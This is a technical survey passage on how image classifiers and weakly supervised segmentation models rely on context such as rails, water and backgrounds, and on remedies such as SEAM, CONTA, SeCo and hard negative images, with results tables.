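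In *Hard ImageNet* (2022), Moayeri, Singla and Feizi collected outlines for the objects in these 15 classes, including those in 750 validation images. They hid each object by colouring it grey, colouring its whole bounding box grey, or covering the box with a neighbouring piece of the image. With each method, a small DeiT, a type of transformer, still chose the missing object's class from ImageNet's 1,000 more than half of the time. This was several times the rate for a comparison set of more typical classes, such as animals and vehicles.

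They also retrained the last layer of each network to choose among the 15 classes only.

| Network | Object visible | Object grey | Box grey | Box covered with background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 96.8% | 84.2% | 80.5% | 81.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.3% | 75.9% | 69.4% | 67.4% |

Guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. Colouring only the object leaves its silhouette, which may help a little, since accuracy was lower when the whole box was grey. But most of the accuracy remained even then.

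When a network has to choose one of 15 classes for a photograph of a snowy slope with the skis painted out, "ski" is the best answer available. The test therefore shows that the context is enough to identify the class, but not that the network ignores skis when they are visible. The same caution applies to the small sets of pixels that Carter and colleagues found sufficient for classification.

Adding noise is more informative here because the object stays in the picture. Moayeri and colleagues added equal amounts of noise to the object and to the background, and compared the drops in accuracy. They measured "equal amounts" in two ways, because one measure favours large regions and the other small ones. For the 15 classes, background noise often reduced accuracy more than object noise did, though the result was less clear for retrained networks at low noise levels.

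Hard ImageNet also shows how using context can raise a classifier's ordinary accuracy. The standard test procedure resizes each ImageNet photograph and keeps the central square. The objects in these 15 classes are often small and off-centre, and Moayeri and colleagues found that the crop sometimes removed them altogether. A classifier can then match the label only by using what is left in the image. *Corner Cases* (2025) adds that background cues in ImageNet tend to be stronger when the object is smaller or further from the centre. Accuracy on small objects therefore partly measures how well a classifier uses context.

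Xiao and colleagues replaced image backgrounds with ones chosen to cause mistakes, and reported that models could misclassify up to 87.5% of images whose foregrounds they otherwise classified correctly. This figure measures how vulnerable a classifier is to the worst background, not how often an ordinary change of scene would cause an error.

### When the edit itself changes the result

Covering an object also adds the cover itself to the image. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, found a case where this seems to matter. He applied the final layer of ordinary ImageNet classifiers to each grid position before averaging. This is the same calculation as a class activation map, but for all 1,000 classes at once, so each position can be labelled with its highest-scoring class. He then covered the object and counted how often at least one background position was still labelled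 with the object's class.

| Network | Object visible | Object covered |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.5% | 28.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 55.2% | 34.7% |
| Swin | 89.2% | 35.8% |
| MaxViT | 90.3% | 37.9% |

Because Swin and MaxViT can relate distant parts of an image, a background position can carry evidence from the object itself. Their high figures when the object is visible therefore don't imply that they depend more on context. Covering the object removes that evidence, and most of the difference between the networks disappears.

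For some classes, though, the label still appeared in the background when the object was covered. MaxViT predicted "basketball" in the background of 98% of basketball images, and Swin did so in 96%. The figures for "bearskin", the tall fur hat worn by some soldiers, were the same. Karjauv's inspection of the images suggests that players, courts and uniforms were responsible. These classifiers have no "background" class, so they must give every position one of the 1,000 labels, and "basketball" may be the closest match for a piece of court.

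Covering the object sometimes made ResNet-50 predict its class in the background more often. For the jacamar, a tropical bird, the share of images with "jacamar" predicted somewhere in the background rose from 33% to 72%. One explanation is that the foliage always provided evidence for the bird, but the visible bird somehow suppressed that evidence.

Karjauv tested this on one photograph of a garden spider in its web. ResNet-50 labelled the web "spider web" when the spider was visible, but labelled parts of it "garden spider" when the spider was covered. He then used a generative model to remove the spider and fill in the web, and the network again labelled the web "spider web". When he put the same cover on this spiderless picture, the network labelled parts of the web "garden spider" again, whatever the colour of the cover. The web alone was not enough to produce that label, so the cover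 must have contributed. Karjauv stresses that he tested only one image and doesn't know why this happened, but the result is a reason not to treat every response after covering as evidence of context.

To avoid obvious patches, *What Do They See?* (2026) uses realistic inpainting to remove objects from driving scenes, rather than flat colour, blurring or pasting something over the object. A change in the model's output is then more likely to come from the missing object than from an unnatural-looking patch.

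An inpainted picture can be smooth and still make no sense. When Liang and colleagues removed people from photographs, skis and wine glasses were left floating in the air. A classifier may fail to recognise the skis partly because they are floating, not only because the person is missing. The inpainting network may also fill the hole with whatever usually appeared in similar places in its training data.

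One useful check is to repeat the experiment with a different inpainting method. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) did this with 1,306 edited scenes, and its main result, a gap between people and 19 vision-language models, remained. This makes it less likely that artifacts from one method caused the result, but both methods could still make the same error, such as leaving a wine glass in mid-air.

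The other check is to edit a different part of the image. Shetty and colleagues flipped the removed object's outline horizontally and inpainted that area instead. In their examples, this barely changed the output, while removing the object changed it greatly. However, they used this check on a segmentation model, not on the classifier with the 34% violation rate. If inpainting left traces of a mouse, such as its shadow or cable, those traces could keep the "mouse" score high.

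### Models trained with pixel labels

Shetty and colleagues trained the segmentation model in that check on full outlines of objects from 140 categories in ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which annotators had labelled the pixels. If tags were the only cause of context dependence, this model should not have depended on context.

Removing the cars from a photograph noticeably changed the IoU for road in 21% of cases and for sidewalk in 22%. Some other dependencies were more reasonable. For example, removing a plant often affected how the model labelled the pot, because an empty pot looks like a bin. Removing an object could also improve the results, as when the model labelled ceiling lights better after a lamp was removed.

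Unedited photographs gave a similar result for cars. The table shows the IoU for 258 validation photographs with cars and 149 without, before and after the researchers added edited images to the training data.

| | Road, with cars | Road, without cars | Sidewalk, with cars | Sidewalk, without cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| With edited images | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

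The model probably used cars to tell roads from sidewalks, because removing cars from a given street changed its output, and training on edited images raised its scores on photographs of streets without cars. Those streets may also be harder to label for other reasons, such as less distinct kerbs.

Context dependence therefore has causes other than image-level tags. A network trained with a label for every pixel can still use the rest of the image to decide what a pixel shows, and it will do so if that works on the training data. But pixel labels directly penalize the network for labeling rails "train" in a training photograph, whereas tags don't if the train is also present. So context can make a tag-trained model get both the name and the outline of an object wrong, while training on pixel labels protects the outline much more.

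In *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026) separated these two errors. They trained segmentation models on Waterbirds with outlines of the birds, and on COCO photographs of cats and dogs. In one version of the training data, the type of animal was unrelated to the background. In the other, 95% of images showed an animal with its matching background, such as a water bird on water or a cat indoors. Both versions had almost the same number of images, and the test sets had equal numbers of every combination of animal and background.

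Their main measure is the share of object pixels that the model assigns to the wrong kind of object. If 0 is background, 1 and 2 are the two kinds of object, $y_i$ is the correct label of pixel $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction, then

$$\text{Flip} = \frac{\#\{i:\ y_i \in \{1,2\},\ \hat{y}_i \in \{1,2\},\ \hat{y}_i \neq y_i\}}{\#\{i:\ y_i \in \{1,2\}\}}$$

The remaining object pixels are either correct or missed, which means that the model called them background. These are the results for a ResNet-50 model with ordinary cross-entropy training:

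| Test set | Training data | Correct | Flipped | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Unrelated | 91.6% | 5.7% | 2.6% |
| Waterbirds | 95% matching | 83.4% | 12.6% | 4.0% |
| Cats and dogs | Unrelated | 80.6% | 8.4% | 11.0% |
| Cats and dogs | 95% matching | 77.4% | 11.6% | 10.9% |

On Waterbirds, the model still found nearly all of the bird but misclassified it more often, with both networks and all four training methods that Achara and colleagues tried. The effect on cats and dogs was smaller and less consistent. Flips increased in six of the eight combinations of network and method and decreased in the other two. Waterbirds is made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so the real photographs of cats and dogs are probably a better guide to the size of the effect.

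Achara and colleagues also replaced either the background or the object with a flat average colour. When the background was replaced, models trained on matching combinations still flipped somewhat more pixels than the other models, especially on Waterbirds. The correlation had apparently affected how these models processed the bird itself, so removing the context at test time doesn't undo all of its influence.

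The opposite test, which replaces the bird with flat colour, is less convincing. Models trained on matching combinations still marked the bird's area with an IoU of about 0.8 or more on Waterbirds. Achara and colleagues conclude that models can locate the bird from the background alone. But a flat patch in the shape of a bird reveals exactly where the bird was, which seems a simpler explanation.

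### Counting distractor pixels

For segmentation from tags, the most direct measure is how much of a distractor ends up inside the predicted outline. Lee and colleagues measured this with the confusion ratio. For a class $c$, such as trains, and a distractor $k$, such as rails, it is

$$m_{k,c} = \frac{FP_{k,c}}{TP_c}$$

where $FP_{k,c}$ is the number of pixels of $k$ that the method wrongly labels as $c$, and $TP_c$ is the number of pixels of $c$ that it labels correctly. A ratio of 0.1 means one wrongly labelled rail pixel for every ten correctly labelled train pixels. VOC's own outlines count rails simply as background, so Lee and colleagues used PASCAL-Context, which has pixel labels for the whole scene.

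Unlike IoU, this ratio identifies a particular distractor. But it also falls when a method finds more of the object, even if it makes the same mistake with the rails. Suppose a train has 1,000 pixels and three methods make these predictions, with rails as their only false positives:

| Train pixels found | Rail pixels included | Confusion ratio | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
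| 800 | 100 | 0.125 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The second method includes as many rails as the first but looks four times better at avoiding them. The third has the best ratio because it marks almost nothing. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, two methods had the same ratio of 0.01 for trains and platforms, but their IoUs for trains were 36.3 and 73.0.

The ratio also depends on the photographs, since a photograph of a small train on a wide stretch of track has more rail pixels to get wrong. A lower ratio is good evidence of less confusion only if the method finds about as much of the train as before. Dividing by the total number of rail pixels instead would measure the share of rail pixels the method mislabels, regardless of how much of the train it finds.

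## How far do remedies get that use nothing but tags?

The oldest remedies for maps trained on tags deal with partial coverage. If a map marks only the front of a locomotive, they try to spread it over the whole train. But the map can spread to the rails as easily as to the carriages, and the image's tag is correct either way.

### Erasing the strongest evidence

Erasing methods hide whatever a classifier relies on most, then train it to predict the tag from the rest of the image. Choe and colleagues describe several versions. Hide-and-seek divides each training photograph into a grid and hides random squares, so the front of the locomotive sometimes disappears. Adversarial complementary learning (ACoL) gives one network two classification heads. It computes the first head's class activation map, erases the features wherever that map is high, and trains the second head on what remains. If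 the first head responds to the locomotive, the second must use something else, ideally the carriages.

It is hard to know when to stop erasing. Once the erased region covers the whole train, the photograph still has the tag "train", and the network can only predict it from context. Erasing then has the same effect as a wall in front of the train. In the invented collection of 1,000 photographs from the occlusion example, rails appear in 90 of the 100 photographs tagged "train" and in 18 of the other 900. If a method erased every train completely, there would be 108 photographs of bare rails, 90 of them tagged "train". The best prediction for bare rails would then be an 83% chance of "train", up from 60% when only 30 trains were hidden.

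A limit on the erased area would prevent this, but the right limit depends on how much of the photograph the train fills, which the tag doesn't record.

### Consistency under transformations

SEAM, a method from 2020, instead relies on a fact about outlines: if someone shrinks a photograph, the correct outline shrinks with it. A classifier's map often changes in other ways as well. SEAM therefore adds a penalty that is essentially

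$$\lVert M(A(I)) - A(M(I)) \rVert$$

where $I$ is the photograph, $A$ is a transformation such as resizing, and $M$ produces the localisation map. The penalty is zero when transforming the photograph and then computing the map gives the same result as computing the map and then transforming it.

This requirement is sensible, but it doesn't separate a train from its rails. The rails shrink along with the train, so a map that covers both can satisfy it perfectly.

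On VOC, Lee and colleagues found that SEAM's maps were better than plain class activation maps when averaged over all classes, with an mIoU of 55.4 against 48.0. But SEAM's maps were worse for boats and trains, and their confusion ratio (distractor pixels wrongly given to the class, per correct pixel) was higher in every case tested.

| Class and distractor | Confusion ratio, plain map | Confusion ratio, SEAM | IoU, plain map | IoU, SEAM |
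|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat, water | 0.74 | 1.13 | 33.1 | 30.7 |
| Train, railroad | 0.11 | 0.24 | 52.9 | 48.6 |
| Train, platform | 0.09 | 0.20 | 49.6 | 45.5 |

Trains on rails are the field's favourite example, but boats fared far worse. SEAM marked more water as "boat" than it marked boat.

The confusion ratio can also rise because a method finds less of the object, but a rough calculation suggests that SEAM finds slightly more of the boat. If water accounted for all the false positives, a ratio $m$ and an IoU of $u$ would imply that the map covers a share $u/(1-mu)$ of the boat pixels. That share is 44% for the plain map and 47% for SEAM. The area of water marked as boat, as a share of the true boat area, rises from 32% to 53%.

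Lee and colleagues explain that SEAM is designed to cover the whole object and is prone to including pixels that always accompany it, while the plain map covers only the most distinctive region. The plain map's lower confusion ratio is therefore partly due to its poor coverage.

Better coverage doesn't always do this much harm. The method that removed the sigmoid from the loss improved results for both boats and trains, though by less than for the average class. ICD, a method in the same comparison as SEAM, lowered the ratio for boats to 0.47 and raised their IoU to 41.4. But one version of ICD also uses saliency maps, and Lee and colleagues don't specify in their table which version produced these figures.

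### Using the companion's tag

If the distractor has its own tag, a method can try to separate the two classes directly. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, did this for classification on COCO-Stuff, which has tags for 171 kinds of objects and surroundings. They trained an ordinary classifier, used the bias score described earlier to find the companion that most affected each class, and then worked on the 20 most affected classes. For skis, the companion was a person, and the training set had 2,209 photographs of skis with a person and 29 of skis without one.

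Their first method penalises overlap between the two class activation maps. For each photograph with both tags, it multiplies the maps position by position and adds the result to the loss:

$$L_O = \sum_i \text{CAM}(i,\text{ski}) \odot \text{CAM}(i,\text{person})$$

If the ski map lies on the skier, the product is large. But the product is symmetric, so the network can lower it by moving either map, even to a place with neither a ski nor a person. Singh and colleagues therefore added a second penalty that keeps both maps close to those of the original classifier.

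This is circular, because the original ski map is the one that needs correcting. If that map lies mostly on the skier, one penalty pushes the new map off the skier and the other pulls it back. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, rebuilt the method from scratch and found that it was sensitive to the balance between the two penalties. With the published settings, their maps drifted far from the objects. They got the best results by making the pull towards the original maps ten times as strong.

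The other method, feature splitting, divides the features before the final layer into two halves and doesn't use maps. When a training photograph shows skis without a person, the method replaces one half with its recent average and updates only the weights of the other half, so that half has to learn to recognise skis from the skis themselves. Photographs with both tags train both halves. The method also gives the rare photographs of skis without a person more weight, equal to the square root of the ratio of photographs with both tags to photographs with skis alone. For skis that is $\sqrt{2209/29}$, or about 8.7.

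The table compares these methods with some simpler ones. The figures are mAP for the 20 classes.

| Training | Without the companion | With the companion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.5 | 66.2 |
| Overlap penalty | 26.4 | 64.9 |
| Feature splitting | 28.8 | 66.0 |
| Ten times the weight on photographs without the companion | 30.4 | 60.8 |
| Removing all photographs with both | 28.4 | 28.7 |

Feature splitting is the best compromise, because it gains 4.3 points on photographs where the companion is missing and loses almost nothing on the others. Reweighting the rare photographs helps more where the companion is missing, but loses 5.4 points where it is present. Removing photographs that contain both classes greatly reduces performance where the companion is present.

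Some individual results are based on very little data. Singh and colleagues report a gain of 24.2 points for skis, but Kim and colleagues count only nine test photographs that show skis without a person. The average over 20 classes is more reliable. Kim and colleagues also found that feature splitting helped on COCO-Stuff, a set of clothing photographs and UnRel's unusual scenes, but lowered performance on a set of animal photographs. They found that the extra weight on rare photographs was central to the method's success.

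Here the separating information clearly comes from the tags. The 29 photographs of skis without a person show that the tag "ski" doesn't depend on people, and the method makes the network use this evidence, which ordinary training neglects. But the method requires a tag for the companion object and at least a few photographs without that object. VOC has no tag for rails, so neither method can work on its trains without more annotation.

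### Adjusting for context

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Intervention for Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, treat context as a confounder, meaning a common cause that makes two things appear related. Their method is called CONTA, short for context adjustment. Its causal graph has four nodes: the context $C$, the image $X$, the tags $Y$, and a representation $M$ of how the context appears in that particular image. The arrows are

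$$C \to X, \qquad C \to M \leftarrow X, \qquad X \to Y \leftarrow M$$

Context ($C$) affects both what is in the picture ($X$) and, through $M$, the tags ($Y$). This creates a "backdoor path", $X \leftarrow C \to M \to Y$, through which floor pixels can become associated with the tag "sofa" even though they aren't part of a sofa.

The standard way to block such a path is backdoor adjustment. It considers each context $c$ separately, then averages the predictions using how common each context is overall:

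$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_c P(Y \mid X, M=f(X,c))\,P(c)$$

An ordinary classifier in effect weights each context by $P(c \mid X)$, its probability given the image. Suppose a patch of floor appears with a sofa 80% of the time in living rooms and 10% of the time in gyms. If 90% of such patches come from living rooms, the ordinary prediction for a sofa is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. The adjusted prediction weights each context by its overall frequency instead. If living rooms and gyms are equally common, it is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, so the floor counts for less.

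This calculation needs examples of floors in gyms. If trains never appear without rails, the formula can't estimate the effect of one without the other, because there are no examples to estimate it from.

CONTA also has to find the contexts, which are unlabelled. It first trains a classifier and a segmentation model in the usual way. It then averages the segmentation model's predicted masks for each class and uses the results as contexts. Each one is a blurred template of where that class, such as a train, usually appears in a photograph. For each photograph, CONTA blends the templates according to their similarity to the predicted mask and attaches the blend to the classifier's features. It then retrains the classifier, uses the improved maps to produce new masks and templates, and repeats the cycle.

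Zhang and colleagues added CONTA to four existing methods, which raised mIoU on VOC by an average of 2.0 points for both the pseudo-masks and the final segmentation. With SEAM, the pseudo-mask score rose from 63.1 to 65.4. It fell to 62.7 when the classifier was given the predicted mask itself instead of the blended templates, so the gain doesn't come merely from feeding the previous round's output back in.

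It's less clear that the gain comes from removing the influence of context. A template records the position and shape of the predicted trains, but not their surroundings. If the first maps include rails, the "train" template includes the strip at the bottom where rails usually lie, and passes it to the next classifier as part of the train. No rail template counteracts this. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation of the context is ill-posed. Their examples show cleaner boundaries between a person's leg and a horse, but both of those classes have tags. The paper doesn't report scores for individual classes, so the effect on trains and boats is unknown.

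Choosing the number of rounds is another weak point. With SEAM, the pseudo-masks improved for three rounds and then fell back to 64.8 in the fourth. Zhang and colleagues argue that the procedure is guaranteed to converge, but evidently not always on better outlines. They chose three rounds by comparing the results with human-drawn outlines, which a user with only tags wouldn't have.

*Knowledge-guided Causal Intervention for Weakly-supervised Object Localization* (2023) builds a pool of contexts into a single localisation model, which avoids alternating between two models. This is simpler, but a pool learned from tags still needs some source of information to separate object from context.

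### Mixing objects and backgrounds

A more direct approach is to create the missing combinations of object and background. Context decoupling augmentation cuts out objects along their pseudo-masks and pastes them into other photographs. Shortcut-mitigating augmentation tries to separate each image's features into an object part and a background part, then recombines parts from different images.

If the cut-outs were accurate, pasting them into new scenes would supply the photographs that the collection lacks, such as a train in a field. But if a pseudo-mask includes rails, the train is pasted with a strip of track under it in every scene. The platform and overhead wires change from picture to picture while the rails remain, so training on these pictures could even make the model treat rails as a more reliable part of the train. Shetty and colleagues avoided this problem in their edited photographs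 by using human-drawn outlines.

The measured benefit is modest. *Separate and Conquer* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists a segmentation score of 66.1 on VOC for context decoupling augmentation, the same as for SEAM with CONTA on the same kind of network. Even perfect cut-outs might not be enough, since Gairola and colleagues found that pasting in random objects helped much less on real photographs than on artificial scenes.

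### Separating patches

Yang and colleagues propose SeCo, which cuts up photographs instead of pasting things into them. It relies on the idea that a small patch often contains only one class, even when the whole photograph contains several. SeCo takes 12 patches of 64 by 64 pixels from each training photograph. It then uses a class activation map from an intermediate layer to tag each patch as one class, "background", or "uncertain" if the map is too mixed.

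SeCo then applies contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to items that belong together and different features to items that don't. The training pushes patches with the same tag toward similar features, and pushes each patch's features toward a summary of its class computed from whole photographs. Photographs with only one tag count most in those summaries, since their features are least likely to mix classes. SeCo leaves uncertain patches out of the comparison.

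The results are good, but the size of the improvement depends on the comparison. SeCo uses the same type of network as ToCo but a different type from AFA. The figures in brackets are ratios of all false positives to true positives, so they aren't comparable with Lee and colleagues' ratios for particular distractors.

| Class | AFA | ToCo | SeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 59.6 (0.63) | 58.0 (0.75) | 62.2 (0.54) |
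| Boat | 64.6 (0.42) | 43.6 (1.11) | 68.4 (0.32) |
| Sofa | 44.6 (0.57) | 43.8 (0.77) | 57.4 (0.35) |
| Horse | 76.0 (0.14) | 83.4 (0.09) | 85.9 (0.05) |
| All classes | 66.0 (0.36) | 71.1 (0.32) | 74.0 (0.23) |

For boats, SeCo seems to avoid the trade-off between coverage and spill-over. Because these ratios include all false positives, the earlier formula for coverage no longer needs the assumption about water. By that formula, ToCo covers about 84% of boat pixels and SeCo about 88%, with less than a third of ToCo's false positives. But ToCo is unusually bad at boats, and SeCo's improvement over AFA is much smaller.

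Trains were still a problem in 2024. The same formula suggests that SeCo finds about 94% of train pixels, so partial coverage is hardly an issue. Nearly all of the remaining error is the original problem of spill-over into the surroundings, at roughly one wrong pixel for every two right ones. These are only estimates, and the published figures can't be exactly consistent, since the formula gives slightly more than 100% for ToCo's trains.

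The way SeCo tags its patches may explain why. If the map marks rails as train, a patch of rail gets the tag "train", and the contrastive loss pulls its features towards those of carriages. To catch wrong tags, SeCo compares each patch with stored patches that have the same tag, and changes the tag to "uncertain" if the patch resembles too few of them. This check raised mIoU from 72.4 to 74.0. But it relies on wrongly tagged patches being a small minority, which is reasonable for occasional mistakes but not for a distractor that appears in most photographs of the class. If enough rail patches were stored as "train", a new one would resemble many of them and keep the tag. Yang and colleagues accept that some wrong tags and mixed patches remain.

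### Agreement between two kinds of network

Different types of network make different mistakes, so one might be able to correct another. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation via Cross-architecture Consistency Regularization* tests this on industrial smoke in the IJmond region of the Netherlands, where smoke nearly always appears with a chimney. The training set has 1,556 images with smoke and 932 without. In the maps the paper shows, a convolutional network located the smoke fairly well but blurred its edges, while a transformer drew sharper edges but often marked things other than smoke.

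The method first trains a convolutional network, the teacher, and then leaves it unchanged. It trains a transformer, the student, on the same tags with an added penalty for disagreeing with the teacher:

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\left(1 - \frac{f_v \cdot f_r}{\lVert f_v\rVert\,\lVert f_r\rVert}\right)$$

Here $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual classification loss, and $f_v$ and $f_r$ are the features of the transformer and the convolutional network, averaged over all positions. For smoke, a small transformer alone had an IoU of 13.2, an ordinary ResNet-50 had 26.1, and a ResNet-50 with a component from SEAM had 33.6. The student's IoU was 47.4, well above its teacher's.

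This gain is the largest of any method in this section and the hardest to explain. The formula averages features over the whole image, so the penalty doesn't directly convey where the teacher responded. A variant that compared features at each position scored lower, at 43.7. Perhaps matching the teacher's averages only discourages the transformer from using features that the convolutional network lacks, some of which happen to respond to chimneys.

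Requiring the two networks to agree can remove only mistakes they don't share. If both respond to chimneys, a map that marks chimneys satisfies the penalty. Information that separates smoke from chimneys has to come from the 932 images without smoke, some of which probably show the same chimneys when idle, or from the networks' built-in tendencies. Those tendencies may help with smoke but not with rails.

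The researchers scored the maps only on patches with visible smoke, so the result doesn't measure how often the model marks a chimney that isn't smoking. The gain also depends on the settings. The score ranged from 38.6 to 47.4 as $\lambda$ varied between 0.3 and 1.5, and replacing the cosine in the formula with a squared-distance measure reduced it to 33.7, about the same as the teacher's. The dataset has a training part and a test part but no separate validation part, so the researchers seem to have chosen the settings using the test outlines.

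### A comparison on equal terms

That last problem is common, and Choe and colleagues designed an experiment to remove it. They noted that researchers had reported large gains since the class activation map was published. On a collection of bird photographs, for example, the share of images given both the right class and a good box had risen from 49.4% to 62.3%. But the researchers had used different networks and chosen their cut-offs and other settings in different ways.

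Choe and colleagues tuned every method on the same annotated images, trying 30 random settings of each. They used three networks and three datasets, and scored each method at its best cut-off. The table gives each method's difference in score from the plain map, averaged over the networks. The ImageNet scores are based on boxes and the others on pixels, so the overall mean is only a rough summary.

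| Method | ImageNet | Birds | OpenImages | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain class activation map | 62.4 | 70.8 | 60.5 | 64.5 |
| Hide-and-seek | +0.2 | −1.9 | −2.4 | −1.4 |
| ACoL | −1.2 | −5.5 | −4.2 | −3.7 |
| Self-produced guidance | −0.2 | −1.4 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| Attention-based dropout | −0.7 | −1.2 | −3.3 | −1.8 |
| CutMix | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Training on the annotated images | 65.6 | 85.0 | 66.4 | 72.3 |

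None of the five methods beat the plain map on average. Self-produced guidance trains the network on outlines derived from its own maps, and CutMix pastes pieces of one photograph into another and mixes their tags in proportion. The other three rely on erasing, and Choe and colleagues found that these three generally produced better maps when they erased less.

The cut-off used to turn a map into a box explains much of the difference from the published results. In one photograph of a duck, the plain map peaked sharply on the face, while the erasing methods gave the body higher scores. At a fixed cut-off, their flatter maps produced a bigger and better box, but when each method used its best cut-off, the boxes were about equally good. The erasing methods had raised the scores on the body without separating the duck much better from its surroundings. Some of the published gains also came from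 better classification, because the usual measure counted a box only if the predicted class was right. Hide-and-seek raised classification accuracy by 2.8 points on average, even though its maps were slightly worse.

For the last row of the table, Choe and colleagues trained a simple localisation model directly on the annotated images that the other methods had used for tuning. It beat the plain map by almost 8 points. The images were few per class but not in total, with 10 for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, about 5 for each of 200 bird species, and 25 for each of 100 classes in OpenImages. With the oldest network, the advantage was only 0.8 to 1.6 points. Still, anyone who has outlines for tuning could apparently get more from them by training on them directly.

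The five methods date from 2017 to 2019, and the comparison covers localising one object per photograph, so it doesn't show how well later segmentation methods work. In localisation, Cole and colleagues still found little progress beyond plain maps in 2022. Segmentation from tags has improved much more. SeCo scored 74.0 on VOC in 2024. Yang and colleagues' baseline scored 54.2 on the same type of network, and that network scored 82.3 when trained on full outlines. SeCo's gain of nearly 20 points over the baseline is too large to be explained by the choice of cut-off.

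But Yang and colleagues didn't compare SeCo with a model trained on a few annotated photographs, so their results don't show whether tags alone are now the better choice. In the smoke experiments, the best cut-off would have raised the student's score from 46.3 to 57.2 before any other refinement, but finding that cut-off requires outlines.

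## What extra information separates an object from its companions?

Full outlines would show where a train ends, but much less information can be enough to remove the rails from its map. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers tried three sources that take less work than outlines: a person's judgement of what a network's features show, photographs of rails without trains, and maps of what stands out in an image, produced by a separate model. More recent methods try to make or find the photographs without trains automatically.

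### Labelled feature clusters

A network can give rails and carriages the same score for "train" and still represent them differently in its internal features. Kolesnikov and Lampert's 2016 method, micro-annotation, relies on this difference. The image-level labels may not be enough to determine which group of features belongs to the train, but a person can tell in a few seconds, and that one answer applies to the whole collection.

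For each class, the method collects features from a late convolutional layer at every position in the training photographs where the class activation map exceeds 20% of its maximum. It scales each feature vector $\phi$ to length 1, then groups the vectors by spectral clustering, which links every pair according to their inner product (high if they point in similar directions) and divides the pool where the links are weakest. This calculation also gives eigenvalues, which are close to zero when the pool splits cleanly. The number of eigenvalues below 0.7 determines the number of clusters, from two to four.

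The annotator sees about a dozen training photographs with a heatmap for each cluster, and marks each cluster as object or distractor. At position $u$, the heatmap for cluster $C$ is

$$H_u(C) = \langle \phi_u, a_C\rangle$$

where $a_C$ is the average of the vectors in the cluster. In a new photograph, each position is matched to the cluster with the highest value. If that cluster is a distractor, the method sets the class score there to $-\infty$, so the position can never count as train. The network itself doesn't change.

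Kolesnikov and Lampert tried this on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. All but 56 classes had only two clusters, so the annotator gave roughly 2,100 yes-or-no answers. This took less than six hours, or about 20 seconds per class. The annotator found distractors in 182 classes. In the rest, the clusters usually showed different parts of the object.

A prediction counted as correct if the right class was among the network's five guesses and its box had an IoU of at least 0.5. This score rose by an average of 4.9 percentage points across the 182 classes. Speedboats went from 42% to 80% and snowmobiles from 32% to 60%. Averaged over all 1,000 classes, the gain is only about 0.9 points, so it is easy to miss in a benchmark average.

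Some classes got worse, mostly because of how the boxes were drawn and scored. A box around a whole person often overlaps a bath towel by more than half, so it counts as a correct box for the towel. If the towel fills 55% of the person's box, a map that highlights the whole person scores 0.55 and passes. Removing the person from the map might leave a box around only 40% of the towel, which fails. Sandals got worse because the method draws its box around the largest connected region of the map, and the foot connects the straps. Without the foot, the box may contain only one piece of the sandal.

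On VOC, the annotation took a few minutes and turned up distractors for just two of the twenty classes, boats and trains. Kolesnikov and Lampert retrained a segmentation model on the corrected maps, and its test IoU rose by 14.2 points for boats and 18.9 for trains. They also found that the second-smallest eigenvalue helps predict which classes need annotation. Annotating the 15% of ImageNet classes with the lowest values gave half the total improvement.

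The method can't help if rails and wheels end up in the same cluster, because then neither answer is right. It also only removes positions, so it can't extend a map from the front of a locomotive to the carriages. Lee, Oh and colleagues object that the answers apply to only one network, so a person has to repeat the work for every new one. For VOC that takes a few more minutes per network, which seems tolerable unless someone is training dozens.

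### Hard negative images

A hard negative image doesn't contain the object, but a classifier scores it as if it did. For "train", an example is a photo of empty track. People who build image collections often discard such images. The VOC 2007 organisers kept 9,963 of 44,269 candidate images. In 2022, Lee, Oh and colleagues proposed W-OoD, a method that uses discarded images. "OoD" stands for out-of-distribution, which here means images with none of the target classes.

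Recreating VOC's own discarded images wasn't practical, so they used OpenImages, another large collection, and left out every image labelled with a VOC class. They ran an ordinary tag-trained classifier on the rest and kept the images where it gave some class a probability of at least 0.5. This step drops images such as a fish in an aquarium, which are no use for teaching the classifier about rails. A person then removed the images that did contain the object, which left 5,190. If one in five candidates had contained it, the person would have had to check about 6,490 images.

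The classification loss treats a hard negative $\tilde{x}$ as an image with no tags at all:

$$L_{\text{cls}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\Big[\ell\big(F_c(x),\,y_c\big) + \ell\big(F_c(\tilde{x}),\,0\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an ordinary training photograph, $F_c$ is the prediction for class $c$, and $\ell$ is binary cross-entropy. This is very close to what Choe and colleagues suggested for ducks, which was to add water to the images without ducks so that water becomes a weaker predictor of the tag.

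But the zero label did little by itself. The mIoU of the maps on VOC's training images went from 49.5 to 50.0, which could be chance, since repeated runs of the full method had a standard deviation of 0.33. Perhaps the network learned to recognise empty track and give it a low score, without weakening its response to rails under a train.

Most of the gain depended on a second loss, which compares whole photographs by their features $z$ just before the final layer:

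$$L_d = \sum_{c:\,y_c=1}\lVert z(x)-p_c\rVert \;-\; \sum_{k\in K}\lVert z(x)-q_k\rVert$$

The first term pulls a photograph towards $p_c$, the average for its class, and the second pushes it away from $q_k$, the averages for clusters of hard negatives. Lee, Oh and colleagues sorted the negatives into 50 clusters because the false alarms for "bird" include lakes and trees, and an average of the two would resemble neither. $K$ contains the ten clusters closest to the photograph. The total loss is $L_{\text{cls}} + 0.007\,L_d$, and with it the maps reached 53.3.

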